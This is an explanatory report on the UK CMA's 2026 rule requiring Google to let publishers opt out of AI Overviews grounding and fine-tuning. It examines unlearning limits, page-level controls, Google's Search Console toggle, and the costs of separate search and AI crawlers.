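Publishers did not get the separate fine-tuning control that many had asked for. The CMA thought that a control for each use might work but could be more onerous, and that too many settings would make it harder for publishers to choose sensibly. Google-Extended therefore covers several uses at once, so a site that uses it to stay out of fine-tuning in Search also withdraws from the training of Gemini and from grounding in the Gemini app, which means the app won't cite it.

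### The costs, and the missing evidence

The CMA expected the added cost of including fine-tuning to be modest. It reasoned that direct costs would be limited because Google could build on Google-Extended, which already covered training, and because some of the engineering would overlap with work Google already had to do for the grounding control.

Respondents to the consultation had mixed opinions. The Consumer Choice Centre warned that a separate training control could complicate Google's operations and reduce product quality or slow the improvement of its models. Google repeated that the wider control could damage its ability to innovate.

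The CMA's assessment of the wider harm is harder to judge. It accepted that withdrawals might have some effect on quality but did not expect a significant one, because Google has a very large index and can pay publishers whose content it needs. The CMA first applied this reasoning to grounding, where it works well. If one gardening site drops out of an AI Overview, others can take its place and the searcher still gets an answer. The reasoning offers less reassurance to a site whose own pages Google has begun to underrate, because the other pages searchers find are its competitors.

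The rule applies only to AI answers shown to people in the UK, so Google might need one fine-tuned model for the UK and another for everywhere else if it wanted to keep using withheld pages for answers in other countries. The CMA saw no evidence that grounding would require separate models, but recognised that limiting the fine-tuning control to UK users might add costs. Google could avoid those costs by respecting publishers' choices worldwide.

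Several of the passages that matter most are missing from the published decision:

- Part of Google's case against including fine-tuning, along with the whole of a supporting footnote.
- The main reason for the CMA's view that the wider costs would be modest. The published sentence reads "likely to be modest because", followed by a gap.
- A phrase describing which of Google's models have to take account of withdrawals.
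- Something that Google "indicated" to the CMA, on which the regulator relied when it judged that the extra cost of a UK-only control would be modest.

The CMA is allowed to leave out confidential business information, and details of how Google builds its ranking models clearly qualify. But the omissions come where a reader would want to know how far ranking and answering share models. Outsiders can see that Google's resistance softened and that the CMA found the burden acceptable, but they cannot check the technical facts that persuaded the CMA.

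### Removing what a model has already learned

Google's concession covered only future fine-tuning, not the removal of pages that a model had already learned from, which is a very different technical task.

Before training a model, Google checks each page against its list of refusals and leaves any that match out of the training data.

Once training has begun, the page no longer exists in the model as a separate item. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and slightly adjusts a very large number of parameters to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. After many thousands of rounds, the lawn article's faint influence is spread across the model and mixed with that of every other page on weeds. Subtracting the original adjustment would not remove that influence, because every later adjustment started from parameters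 the article had already affected.

The sure way to remove a page's influence is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the page, then repeat the training without it. For a fine-tuned model, that means redoing the fine-tuning. If the page was also in the parent Gemini model's training data, Google would have to train Gemini again, at enormous expense, and might have to repeat the process if another refusal arrived the next day.

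Researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of training data from a model without fully retraining it, a field known as machine unlearning. The Guardian Media Group cited one of the main tests, *MUSE* (2024), in its response and asked Google to clarify whether it had a technical solution. In *MUSE*, Weijia Shi and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on language models of seven billion parameters, using news articles and the Harry Potter books as the text to forget. Most of the methods at least partly stopped the models from reciting the text, but all except one left strong statistical signs that the models had trained on it. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks, and they worked poorly for large removals or repeated requests, both of which publishers' opt-outs would involve.

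These models were small by 2026 standards, and methods may have improved since. But Google's claim that removal is infeasible was consistent with the published research, and the CMA accepted it in the notes, which expressly exempt Google from removing pages it has already added to a model.

The CMA gave Google until 3 December 2026 to implement the training control. Models trained on a newspaper's archive before the newspaper opted out can keep writing AI Overviews for as long as Google uses them. If Google builds a new model by further training an old one, the new model will retain some of what the old one learned.

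## Whether pages can be kept out of AI answers but stay in search results

Google can keep a page out of an AI answer, but still in the index and the list of links, by not giving the page to the model when somebody searches. Removing a page from a model that has already been trained on it is difficult. Google was already doing something close to the first of these in January 2026, and by September it had given site owners around the world a switch for it. The harder question was how precise the switch should be, and in particular whether publishers should be able to withhold single pages.

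### How Google grounds an AI Overview

When Google's model splits a question about a weedy lawn into several related searches (query fan-out), the ranking systems return a separate list of pages for each. A page about moss that doesn't rank for the original question may rank near the top for one of the extra searches. According to Google's 2025 explainer *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google built its core web ranking systems into AI Overviews so that the top web results would support the answers.

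Google can also fetch pages for its Gemini models with FastSearch, which the September 2025 remedies decision describes as quicker because it retrieves fewer documents. Google's current guide for site owners mentions only its core ranking systems, not FastSearch, so outsiders can't tell which supplies the pages for a given AI Overview. In both cases, Google's systems choose and rank a set of pages before the model writes from them.

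The model writes its answer from the relevant passages, and Google chooses which links to show with it rather than simply listing what the model read. Google said in earlier guidance that its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, so it can show a wider range of links than an ordinary search would. It also said that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so they may link to different pages for the same question.

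### Where a filter for withheld pages fits

Google can exclude a publisher's pages from an AI answer after retrieving the ranked lists of pages and before writing the answer. The system checks each page against a record of publishers' refusals and discards any that match, and the model writes from the rest. Crawling, indexing and ranking have already happened by then, so the list of links doesn't have to change.

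Google has to check the record again when it adds links, because the models also search for supporting pages as they write. If Google stores answers to common questions for reuse, it also has to delete any that drew on a newly withheld page.

The effect on the answer also depends on whether Google removes withheld pages before or after it shortens the list. If it cuts the list to ten pages and then removes three, the model has seven to work with. If it removes the three first, the next three move up and the model still has ten. Removing them first should do less harm to the answer, especially with a system like FastSearch, which fetches few documents.

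Google was already running a filter at this stage before the CMA proposed anything. Nosnippet kept a page's text out of AI answers, and a related instruction, data-nosnippet, let an owner do the same for part of a page, such as one paragraph. But both instructions also kept that text out of the description under the page's link in search results.

An internal document from the US antitrust case suggests that Google had long understood this. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) describes six approaches Google weighed, from adding nothing to letting sites opt out of AI Overviews alone. One option was to leave the controls as they were but tell the public that nosnippet did more than limit display. According to the document, excerpted in Briefly's *Google Had Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI*, publishers could use the tag to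 limit how much of their content went into grounding, although Google "positioned" it at the time as "display only".

Nate Hake, who posted the document on X, said it showed that Google had drawn a "hard red line" against giving publishers a choice. An option listed in the document might still have taken a lot of work to build. But the document makes it harder to believe that Google needed to find out in 2026 whether it could limit grounding separately.

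### An illustration with ten pages

In this example, which uses invented pages, Google's systems fetch ten candidate pages for the question about the weedy lawn, and the model writes an answer that makes six points. A gardening site (page 1), a newspaper (page 5) and a soil specialist's blog (page 9) then withhold their pages from grounding. For simplicity, no other pages move up to replace them.

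| Point in the answer | Pages that support it | Pages left after the withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Dig out the weeds by hand | 1, 3, 6 | 3, 6 |
| Use a selective weedkiller | 1, 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| Mow less closely | 1, 4 | 4 |
| Reseed the bare patches | 8, 10 | 8, 10 |
| Which of five weedkillers worked best in the newspaper's own test | 5 | None |
| Plantains can be a sign of compacted soil | 9 | None |

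The answer keeps four of its six points. The gardening site had supported three of those four, more than any other page, but readers lose no information when it withdraws because other sites give the same advice. The answer loses the newspaper's test and the specialist's remark about soil because each appeared on only one page.

Even those losses might not be complete. The model may have learned in training that plantains grow in compacted soil, and could still state this without a page to link to. The filter only removes withheld pages, so if another site has reported the newspaper's result and hasn't withheld its page, Google could use that version.

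All ten pages keep their positions, titles and snippets in the ordinary results. A user who scrolls past the AI Overview still finds the gardening site listed first.

Leaving pages out of an AI answer is easy when ten pages cover the same common problem. If a question had only two good sources and both withheld their pages, Google would have to show a less complete answer or no AI Overview.

### The argument over single pages

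Google said the control it was developing in March was for whole sites. The CMA wanted it to work for directories and single pages too. In its final decision, the CMA said this would make the control usable for publishers who were able to withdraw some of their pages but not all. It expected wider use to give Google more reason to make inclusion worthwhile for publishers. The Financial Times, the travel company Trainline and Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, were among those who told the CMA that page-level control would help publishers negotiate over their content.

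Google objected that page-level control would mean constantly re-crawling pages as their owners opted them in and out. If the control were a tag in the page's code, Googlebot would have to fetch the page to see that the tag had changed. But Googlebot already revisits pages and reads the nosnippet tag when it does, so it could read a new tag on the same visits. Google would need extra visits only if it had to act on a change before its next regular visit, which can be months away.

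Some publishers asked for controls that would take effect quickly and that software could operate automatically. Google told the CMA that a duty to provide these would be disproportionate and wouldn't make the controls more effective. Google has a point about crawling, since a tag that took effect within hours would probably require it to crawl pages more often. But the CMA noted that Google already offers several ways to remove pages from its index, and could in principle do the same for this control. For example, if owners gave Google a list of addresses, it could withhold those pages from AI answers without fetching them again.

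The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence that page-level control would require more crawling, though it had not measured this itself. Google runs the crawler and was in the best position to produce figures, but the published documents contain none.

Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association argued that page-level control was technically feasible and that Google could provide it with a tag like those it already supports. The CMA agreed that Google offered comparable detail in other settings. It also reasoned that the controls were unlikely to be very burdensome, because Google had announced that it was voluntarily building an opt-out. That opt-out was only for whole sites, so it is weaker evidence about the burden of page-level control. The CMA's decision contains no separate cost estimate for page-level control. Its footnote on why the CMA rejected Google's claim of disproportionate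 cost cites a paragraph about separate controls for each use or feature, not about control by page.

Nosnippet is better evidence because Google already follows this instruction on individual pages and keeps their text out of AI answers. A new tag would still take work. For instance, Google would have to decide which instruction to follow when a page's tag conflicts with the setting for its directory.

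Google's third objection, as it told the CMA, was that both it and publishers would suffer if it built one kind of page-level control and the industry then settled on a different standard. Sites might have to maintain two sets of instructions, and Google might have to rebuild its system. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns which format to adopt and when, not harm to Search. The CMA responded in the notes to the rule that if a different standard emerges, it will consider changing the requirement, taking into account the burden on Google of meeting both.

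Google also thought that it could find systematic errors in AI answers through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI Overviews, without page-level withdrawals. The CMA didn't dispute that the buttons were useful, but it saw page-level control as a way for a publisher that remained unhappy to withdraw only the affected pages. It gave this as one reason for not making Google set up a complaints process, which might have had to deal with a large share of the sites in Google's index.

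In later discussions, Google told the CMA that it could introduce page-level controls within Search but would need nine months. The CMA redacted part of the explanation for the delay, and the rest mentions only additional engineering work. Google maintained its other objections, including the one about standards.

### What the final rule requires for grounding

The CMA gave Google the nine months and strengthened the duty. In the binding text, it requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from grounding in Search "effectively and efficiently", by directory and by page. It added those words because a control that was awkward to use would deliver few of the benefits it expected.

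Google must also adapt the controls as its AI features change. The CMA kept the draft's exception for open-source datasets, reasoning that they are open to everyone, although many publishers had objected that the legal status of some datasets is disputed.

These duties apply to AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. An American newspaper can therefore keep its pages out of answers that British users see. The CMA didn't want British sites to be able to withdraw while foreign rivals could not, and it thought limiting the duties to UK users would be easy because Google already tracks where its users are.

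The ban on retaliation is broader, because the text doesn't limit it to results shown in the UK. The CMA added it in this form after recognising that publishers might fear losing their rankings in other countries. But the ban covers only the parts of Search outside the generative features, so a publisher's protection depends on which features count as generative.

Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. The page-level duty takes effect on 3 March 2027. Several publishers had said even six months was too long, because they thought Google could build on its existing systems. The rule runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it first.

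### The control Google built

Google announced its control on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the rule. Google described it as a toggle in Search Console that lets site owners decide whether Search's generative features can show their site and use it to ground answers. These features include AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. Google promised not to use the setting as a ranking signal for results outside those features.

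In Search Console, a "property" is a site or a separately registered part of one. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, the owner of a property can include it in the AI features, exclude it, or let it inherit the setting of the larger property that contains it. Sites are included by default.

The control applies to directories through inheritance. The owner of the gardening site could leave the site in AI Overviews but register its lawn care section as a separate property and exclude it. Everything in that section would also be excluded, except where someone had chosen a different setting for part of it. An owner can also exclude the whole site except for one section.

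This works well only if the directories match what the publisher wants to withhold. If a newspaper keeps free and paywalled articles in the same directory, the control can't separate them. It also doesn't give the newspaper a convenient way to withdraw one investigation without also withdrawing the articles around it.

A Search Console setting for the "www" version of a site also doesn't apply to the version without "www", and secure and non-secure addresses can count as separate properties too. If the owner registers the whole domain, all these versions inherit its setting.

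An excluded site's content and links disappear from the AI features, so the site gets no traffic from them. Google says removal generally takes one or two days, though some content may remain longer because of caching and delays in spreading the change through its systems. This is much faster than nosnippet, which takes effect only after Google recrawls the page. The two-day estimate also suggests that Google applies the setting without recrawling every page, which undercuts the crawling objection to any page-level control designed the same way.

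The control leaves several other uses in place:

- Google can still use the site's pages to run Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages.
- The setting has no effect on training. A publisher that also wants to stay out of the training of the models behind AI Overviews has to use Google-Extended.
- It doesn't override a business's decision to take part in services such as Google Ads or Merchant Center, through which shops supply product listings.

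The first of these matters most for Google's argument that AI is built into Search, because Google can still use a page to understand and rank the web after its owner has removed it from AI answers.

### From the UK test to December 2026

Google first offered the control to a subset of site owners in the UK. They could test their settings until 17 June, when Google began to act on them, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The site also recalled that Google had called the work a huge engineering project. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* reported that by 9 July owners were seeing the control on sites based elsewhere. The general release began on 31 August, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, expected everyone to have access soon.

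The reporting tools took longer to complete. On 3 June, Google launched separate reports that showed site owners how often their pages appeared in AI features, but not how often anyone clicked (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The CMA expects Google to report clicks and click-through rates as well. Google began adding both on 1 December, two days before the duty took effect (Schwartz, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, 2026). Owners can now also see the general topics of the searches that led to their pages, and how often the AI answers on a topic linked to those pages. Google doesn't show the individual queries, for privacy reasons.

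Publishers had asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people move between the two in a single search, so separate counts would be unreliable, and the CMA did not insist on them. The CMA does expect Google to label visits from AI features so that publishers can check in their own analytics whether those readers stay, subscribe or buy. Google told site owners in its guide, as it stood on 4 December, that they could identify visits from Google Search in their own analytics, but it did not mention a separate label for visits from AI features.

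Google revised its guidance in the same weeks. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* that on 24 November Google published a document on how it picks the links in AI answers, which the rule requires it to explain publicly. Google then removed the page that had called AI "integral to how Search functions". Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* on 2 December that the old address redirects to Google's guide to AI search. That guide adds a requirement that a site be included in the AI features in Search Console to appear in AI answers.

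The guide describes no equivalent setting for a single page. Publishers who wanted to keep one page out of AI answers without affecting the rest of its directory still had to use nosnippet. Google was not yet in breach, because the page-level duty would not take effect for another three months.

In October, Google added a notice to the control's settings page about cases in which a smaller property's setting overrides that of the property above it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*). Without such a warning, a newspaper could exclude its whole domain and not realise that an earlier choice was keeping one section in.

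The layout of the results page creates a more serious problem. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to news publishers, found Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews on American results for trending news. These carousels are rows of news articles that Google has long shown among the ordinary results. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, pointed out in August that a publisher who opted out of AI could therefore lose its place in Top Stories too.

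The tracking covered American results, and it doesn't show how many publishers lost a place in this way. But the British rule may have the same weakness. If Google moves an ordinary feature inside an AI Overview, a site that has opted out could disappear from that feature without any change to its ranking, and the ban on retaliation applies only outside the AI features. The CMA could argue that a row of news links doesn't depend on generative AI and so falls outside the definition. It said in June that it would monitor how Google was merging AI further into Search and could bring forward more measures if necessary.

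Most of the public information so far on how reliably the control works comes from Google itself. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, but the CMA chose to rely on reports from Google every six months in the first year. In them, Google must explain how it makes sure the controls work and give figures on how many publishers use each one. The CMA will see the full reports and expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version. As of 2 September, the regulator's web page for the rule, CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), listed no reports, but the first was probably not due yet.

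### How much a working control proves

The control refutes the bluntest version of the January warning, found in some press coverage, that forcing Google to offer an AI opt-out could break Search. Google began testing an opt-out 18 weeks after that warning and started releasing it worldwide about three months later, although the CMA's rule covers only answers shown in the UK. If Google had expected the control to damage Search, it would have had good reason to limit it to the UK, though it may also have chosen a worldwide release because a single system was simpler to run.

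But Google had asked in January for controls that were simple and scalable, and the one it built fits that description. It is a setting for sites and directories, in a tool that many owners already use. Google can fairly say that its warning was only about controls that didn't meet those conditions. The launch alone also can't show what would happen if a large share of publishers opted out.

The evidence is thinner for single pages. Google has said that it can build a page-level control, but that doesn't show whether the control would confuse searchers, as Google predicted in February. Nosnippet gives some reason to doubt the prediction, since it has let owners keep single pages out of AI answers for as long as AI Overviews have existed in the UK. It isn't a full test, because publishers who use it lose the description under their link, which gives them a strong reason not to use it. The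 page-level control due in March 2027 would let them keep the description, so Google's prediction will be easier to judge once publishers can use it.

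## Whether Google should use separate crawlers for search and AI

When a site uses Google's opt-out control, Googlebot still fetches its pages, and the site has to trust Google to keep them out of AI answers. Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use a separate crawler for AI, which sites could block. Several participants called for this at a CMA roundtable in February 2026, according to Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, an academic group. Google opposed the idea more strongly than any other publisher measure the CMA considered.

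### Two crawlers instead of one

A crawler sends a name, called its user-agent, with each page request, and a site's robots.txt file can set different rules for different names. Googlebot uses the same name whatever Google will use the page for, so the gardening site can't block it to keep pages out of AI answers without also losing its place in the list of links.

Under crawler separation, Google would send two crawlers with different names. Cloudflare (2026) suggested "Googlebot-search" and "Googlebot-train" in its response to the consultation. The gardening site would add two lines to robots.txt, one naming the AI crawler and one telling it to stay away. The search crawler would keep visiting. The CMA also considered three crawlers: one for search indexing, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding. A site could then refuse training but still appear in AI Overviews.

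A crawler can ignore robots.txt, so a site that wants to enforce its choice can set its firewall to block the crawler it doesn't want.

Google-Extended and the opt-out control in Search Console are labels, not separate crawlers. Publishers use them to tell Google what it may do with pages Googlebot has already fetched.

The two sides often had different versions of separation in mind. Cloudflare said separation was technically straightforward because Google would mainly have to use distinct crawler names. Guardian Media Group said publishers were asking for distinct controls over each use of their pages, and that Google could offer these without duplicating its infrastructure. The costs Google gave the CMA were for a much bigger change, with a second index, new systems to feed it, rules on which Google products could read it, and a separate schedule for revisiting pages.

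Google could avoid much of the expense of a separate AI crawler by checking that a site's robots.txt allows it, then reusing the copy that Googlebot has already fetched. But no second crawler would visit the site, so the publisher would have nothing to block or count, and the arrangement would be much the same as Google-Extended. Publishers would gain the power to block and observe AI crawling only if Google fetched pages separately for AI.

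### What a site could do with a second crawler

Separate crawlers would appeal to publishers mainly because they could act without Google's help. DMG Media pointed out that publishers already have tools that restrict crawlers by address, file type, frequency and location, and that hold crawlers back from breaking news. With two crawlers, a newspaper could let the search crawler fetch an exclusive at once and keep the AI crawler away until the next day. Google's current control is too slow for this and doesn't apply to single pages.

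Separate crawlers would also give publishers more information about why Google fetches their pages. A newspaper's server records every visit from Googlebot, but not what Google will use the page for. DMG Media said that separate crawlers would show, in real time, when and how often Google fetched an article for each purpose. It wanted this information for licence negotiations, so that publishers wouldn't have to rely on Google's figures. The BBC and others told the CMA that a control would not give publishers the same usable data, or the same confidence that Google was respecting their choices.

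Publishers would learn less about value from server logs than DMG hoped, though. Google can fetch an article once, store it and use the copy in many answers, so the number of fetches wouldn't show how many answers the article contributed to. Guardian Media Group raised the problem of stored copies when it discussed Google's reporting.

Separate crawlers would also make it easier to charge for access. DMG Media noted that Cloudflare's tools let a site block an AI crawler, admit it, or refuse it unless its operator pays. These tools are hard to use on Google because few publishers can risk blocking Googlebot. The magazine trade body PPA also asked for separate crawlers. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the change because its crawler-blocking tools would be more useful if sites could use them against Google.

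### How much of the web Googlebot reaches

Cloudflare argued that a combined crawler gives Google an unfair advantage over other AI companies, citing data from its own network. Between 1 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many distinct web addresses as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, nearly 1.8 times as many as OpenAI's GPTBot, more than three times as many as Microsoft's Bingbot and 167 times as many as Perplexity's crawler. Palmieri and Hufnagel wrote in *Google's AI advantage*, a January 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, that Googlebot reached roughly 8 per cent of the addresses Cloudflare sampled.

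They also found that, among sites using Cloudflare's AI-blocking tool between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. These sites aren't typical of the web, because their owners chose to use a blocking tool, but they would probably be the most likely to block Google if they could do so without serious harm to themselves.

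The blocking data supports the publishers' complaint that they can't refuse Googlebot, but the coverage data is weaker evidence that this is why Google reaches more of the web. Relatively few sites blocked Bingbot either, yet it reached less than a third as many addresses as Googlebot. Much of Googlebot's lead probably comes from how widely Google chooses to crawl.

Googlebot also accounts for a large share of all crawling. In June, the CMA put its share at about half of web crawls in May 2025, citing a blog post by Thunderbit, a software vendor. In January, the CMA had used Cloudflare's data to reach a similar figure, 45 per cent of crawl requests. Cloudflare's data is better evidence because the company measures the traffic itself, although only on sites that use its network.

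However, crawlers are only part of a site's traffic. The CMA also used Cloudflare's data to estimate that Google's crawlers make up about 4 per cent of all web traffic. Google warned that its crawling of a site could double, which would raise a typical site's total traffic by about 4 per cent. A small site with few human visitors might see a larger increase.

### Whether other crawlers show that Google could do it

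DMG Media counted at least 24 crawlers and fetchers in Google's documentation and suggested that Google could add another. The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers are far smaller than its main one. In Thunderbit's figures, Google's image crawler made 3.3 per cent of web crawls and its remaining crawlers 4.3 per cent. DMG's count shows that Google can operate crawlers under different names, but it is little evidence of what a second crawler covering the whole web would cost.

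OpenAI and Anthropic provide a closer comparison. As Cloudflare pointed out, both run separate crawlers for different purposes. Their experience shows that separate crawlers can work, but it doesn't show that Google could switch easily, because neither company had to split up an existing crawler as large as Googlebot.

The Association of Online Publishers gave Microsoft as another example, according to the CMA. But Palmieri and Hufnagel, who support separation, wrote that Bingbot combines search and AI crawling just as Googlebot does. Microsoft (2026) sided with Google and told the CMA that separate crawlers would be disproportionate and duplicate technical processing. Microsoft competes with Google in search and had no obvious reason to help it, though it may not have wanted regulators to split up combined crawlers like its own. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also called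 separation disproportionate.

Cloudflare also argued that two specialised crawlers would be more efficient and, in the long term, less complex, because a search crawler needs to fetch pages more broadly and frequently than an AI crawler. This is plausible for training, which doesn't need the latest version of a page, but weaker for AI Overviews, which need much the same fresh pages as ordinary search results.

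### Why the CMA thought a control would work as well

Under the proportionality test, the CMA had to reject separate crawlers if they worked no better than publisher controls and cost more. Supporters of separate crawlers therefore disputed both points, and Cloudflare in particular denied that the two remedies were equally effective.

The CMA kept to its view that the two remedies were "comparably effective". Its main reason was that a second crawler would not stop Google from reusing pages internally. If the gardening site blocks the AI crawler but allows the search crawler so that it can appear in the results, Google still gets a copy of the article on lawn weeds. Neither robots.txt nor a firewall can stop Google from passing that copy to the model that writes AI Overviews. The CMA would have to monitor how Google used pages internally under either remedy.

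DMG Media thought separate crawlers would largely solve this problem, because Google would never have collected the pages publishers withheld from AI for that purpose. This overlooks the copy Google would still collect for search. DMG accepted that the CMA would need to check that the crawlers were separate, but expected this to be easy because crawlers for different purposes behave differently. But outsiders watching the crawlers can't see whether Google moves a page from one of its databases to another.

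However, separate crawlers would save the CMA some work. A control is useful only if Google designs it well, so the CMA has to check that it is precise enough and easy to use. With a separate crawler, as DMG said, publishers could rely on their own blocking tools and would depend less on the design of Google's settings.

OpenAttribution's *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a submission from a developer of tools that measure how content contributes to AI answers, pointed to the rule's exception for open-source datasets. A publisher can block Google and still find its old pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI companies use for training. OpenAttribution argued that separate crawlers would help because a site would enforce its refusal at the point of access. But blocking Google's AI crawler would not stop Google from downloading the archive. Movement for an Open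 Web said that crawling was only one of five ways the CMA had found Google gathering publishers' content, and it warned against a rule limited to what Google's crawlers collect.

OpenAttribution also predicted that most publishers would not opt out if doing so risked any loss of visibility. The same risk would discourage them from blocking an AI crawler, since a site that does either no longer appears in AI Overviews or gets traffic from them.

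The CMA did not think publishers needed to monitor crawling for each purpose in order to make informed choices. It also noted that some supporters of separate crawlers, including Cloudflare, had recognised that well-developed controls could still help publishers.

The CMA was right that separate crawlers would not stop Google from reusing pages internally, but it gave less weight to how they could help publishers trust Google. If Google used a separate crawler for AI, a newspaper whose firewall blocked it would have some evidence of its own that Google wasn't collecting its pages for AI. With a control, the newspaper has only Google's word and the CMA's supervision. Palmieri and Hufnagel reported, without giving examples, that Cloudflare's customers had complained that Google's existing controls failed to prevent unwanted uses. Google told the CMA that the regulator had never found a technical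 failure in those controls.

### A small cost multiplied across the web

The CMA made its own rough estimate of what a second crawler would cost websites. As a guide to how much extra crawling Google might do, it used OpenAI's crawlers, which ran at about 30 per cent of Googlebot's scale in July 2025.

Google's index holds about 100 million gigabytes. The CMA assumed that the extra crawler would fetch 30 per cent of that amount every month, so websites would have to send it 360 million gigabytes a year. At the CMA's price of $0.12 a gigabyte, this would cost them about $43 million (£33 million) a year. The CMA assumed that these costs would begin in the second year, discounted them and averaged them over five years, which gave about £25 million a year. Because Google might crawl more often, the CMA also doubled the amount of data and gave a range of £25 million to £50 million a year.

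The index covers hundreds of billions of pages, so even the top of that range is less than a tenth of a penny per page each year. A gardening site with 1,000 pages would pay less than £1 a year. Guardian Media Group likewise said the extra cost to its own site would be minimal, and DMG Media expected no material increase in server load. The CMA did not dispute this, but said that small costs to individual publishers still add up to a significant total.

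The CMA's estimate could be too high because it used the rate Google's own cloud service charges customers who send out little data, and large sites probably pay less. It also applied the increase to the whole index, as though every site would admit the AI crawler. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because it counted only data transfer and not the work a server does to produce each page.

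If many sites blocked the AI crawler, the increase in crawling would be smaller. DMG Media and Palmieri and Hufnagel suggested that total crawling might even fall below its current level. That could happen only if Googlebot now makes many visits purely for AI, which it could then stop. The CMA's data suggest it doesn't, because Googlebot crawled about as much in November 2024 and July 2025 as it had before Google rolled out AI Overviews at scale. A site that blocked the AI crawler would therefore probably avoid extra load, but its current load wouldn't fall much.

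The CMA also estimated Google's electricity bill for the additional crawling, using a method it called "highly illustrative". It scaled up Common Crawl's published emissions, since Googlebot crawls far more and collects images and code as well as text. The result was 0.15 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5 per cent of Google's total electricity use, at a cost of £30 million to £45 million. That implies a price of 20 to 30 pence per kilowatt-hour, which is probably more than Google pays, given how much power it buys.

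### Which cost estimates outsiders can check

Google's own figures are much larger, and the CMA published most of them only as ranges or with the numbers blacked out.

| Cost of separation | Who estimated it | Published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running a second crawler and index | Google | Over £150 million a year | The exact figure and its breakdown |
| Retraining AI models on pages from the new crawler | Google | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Part of the explanation |
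| Work on competing with AI assistants that Google would have to put off | Google | Billions of pounds a year | The number of billions and the basis for it |
| Costs to websites, hosts and content delivery networks | Google | Hundreds of millions a year | The exact figure |
| Data transfer for websites | CMA | £25 million to £50 million a year | Little, since the working is public |
| Electricity for Google | CMA | £30 million to £45 million a year | Little, since the working is public |

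Google warned the CMA that its estimates were "directional only", because the cost of such a change is hard to forecast. The CMA gave weight to their rough size, not the exact amounts. It did not examine Google's indirect costs in detail because it thought the direct costs were enough to settle the comparison. The largest hidden figure, the billions in postponed work, therefore seems to have had little influence on the outcome.

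OpenAttribution said the CMA should have pressed Google harder before rejecting separation based on figures it had so little confidence in. Guardian Media Group objected that the CMA had counted the costs of separation but not what a less effective remedy might cost publishers. It also thought AI companies might move from crawling to direct data feeds, which would make a second crawler cheaper to run. The CMA accepted that such a shift would lower the cost but considered it very uncertain. It said that even with less duplicated infrastructure, the cost of crawling twice could by itself make separation the more expensive option.

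That conclusion looks sound, even without Google's figures. The CMA's two estimates add up to between £55 million and £95 million a year, and a control that works on pages Google has already fetched avoids most of that cost. Google told the CMA that the control would cost less than separation but gave no firm figure for it, so the size of the difference is unclear. The difference would have mattered more if the CMA had found separation more effective, because the CMA would then have had to decide whether the improvement was worth the money.

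### Whether "costly" means "broken"

Google could afford a second crawler. Guardian Media Group compared the published minimum cost of £150 million with Google's global revenue of more than $346 billion a year. The cost is about 0.06 per cent of that revenue. The full cost would be higher, because the published figure excludes retraining models. The expense is a reason to prefer a cheaper remedy, but it isn't evidence that Search would stop working.

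Separate crawlers need not change much about how ordinary search results work. The search crawler could keep fetching the same pages for the same index, and Google could rank them as it does now. The AI features would change far more because they would have to draw on a separate collection of pages. If Google used one model both to rank pages and to write answers, it would also face the fine-tuning problem again, and would have to decide whether that model could learn from pages collected only for search.

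The AI collection would probably start with large gaps, because many sites already block AI crawlers as a matter of policy and might block a new one from Google too. AI Overviews could then lose many pages whose owners would never have opened Search Console to use Google's opt-out control, which includes sites by default. This would be a serious commercial problem for Google and might make its AI answers worse, but the pages would still be in the list of links.

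Rebuilding systems of this size carries a risk of faults, which may be what Google meant when it warned of major disruption without giving details. Google had also told the CMA that an opt-out control for AI answers would involve "massive complexity", and then released one within months. Separating the crawlers is a much bigger job, so Google may not be able to do it as quickly, but the earlier claim is a reason to ask for details when Google says something is too complex.

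The CMA rejected separate crawlers because of their costs and the risk of unintended consequences, without finding that they would break Search. Cloudflare asked the CMA to commit to imposing them quickly if Google failed to comply or the controls did not work. Guardian Media Group expected to lose the argument in 2026 and said it was setting out its position in case the rule fell short. The CMA did not say whether separate crawlers would be among the further measures it might consider.

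## Whether an opt-out would make Search fragmented or confusing

Separate crawlers would mainly burden Google and websites. But in January, Google warned that new controls could break Search, making it fragmented or confusing for the people who use it.

On the day Google published its post, the CMA wrote in a consultation document that Google had identified no particular costs to users from the proposed opt-out, a control over grounding and display. Google's public warning was about new controls in general, so it doesn't contradict what Google told the CMA. But Google had not explained how users would notice that Search had become fragmented or confusing.

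### What a searcher might notice

If publishers could opt out, an AI answer might omit a leading source, or a page might appear in the results but not in the summary. People in different countries might get different answers, and Google's AI features might behave differently from one another. All of this already happens in Search, so an opt-out would make Search more fragmented or confusing only to the extent that it made these problems more common.

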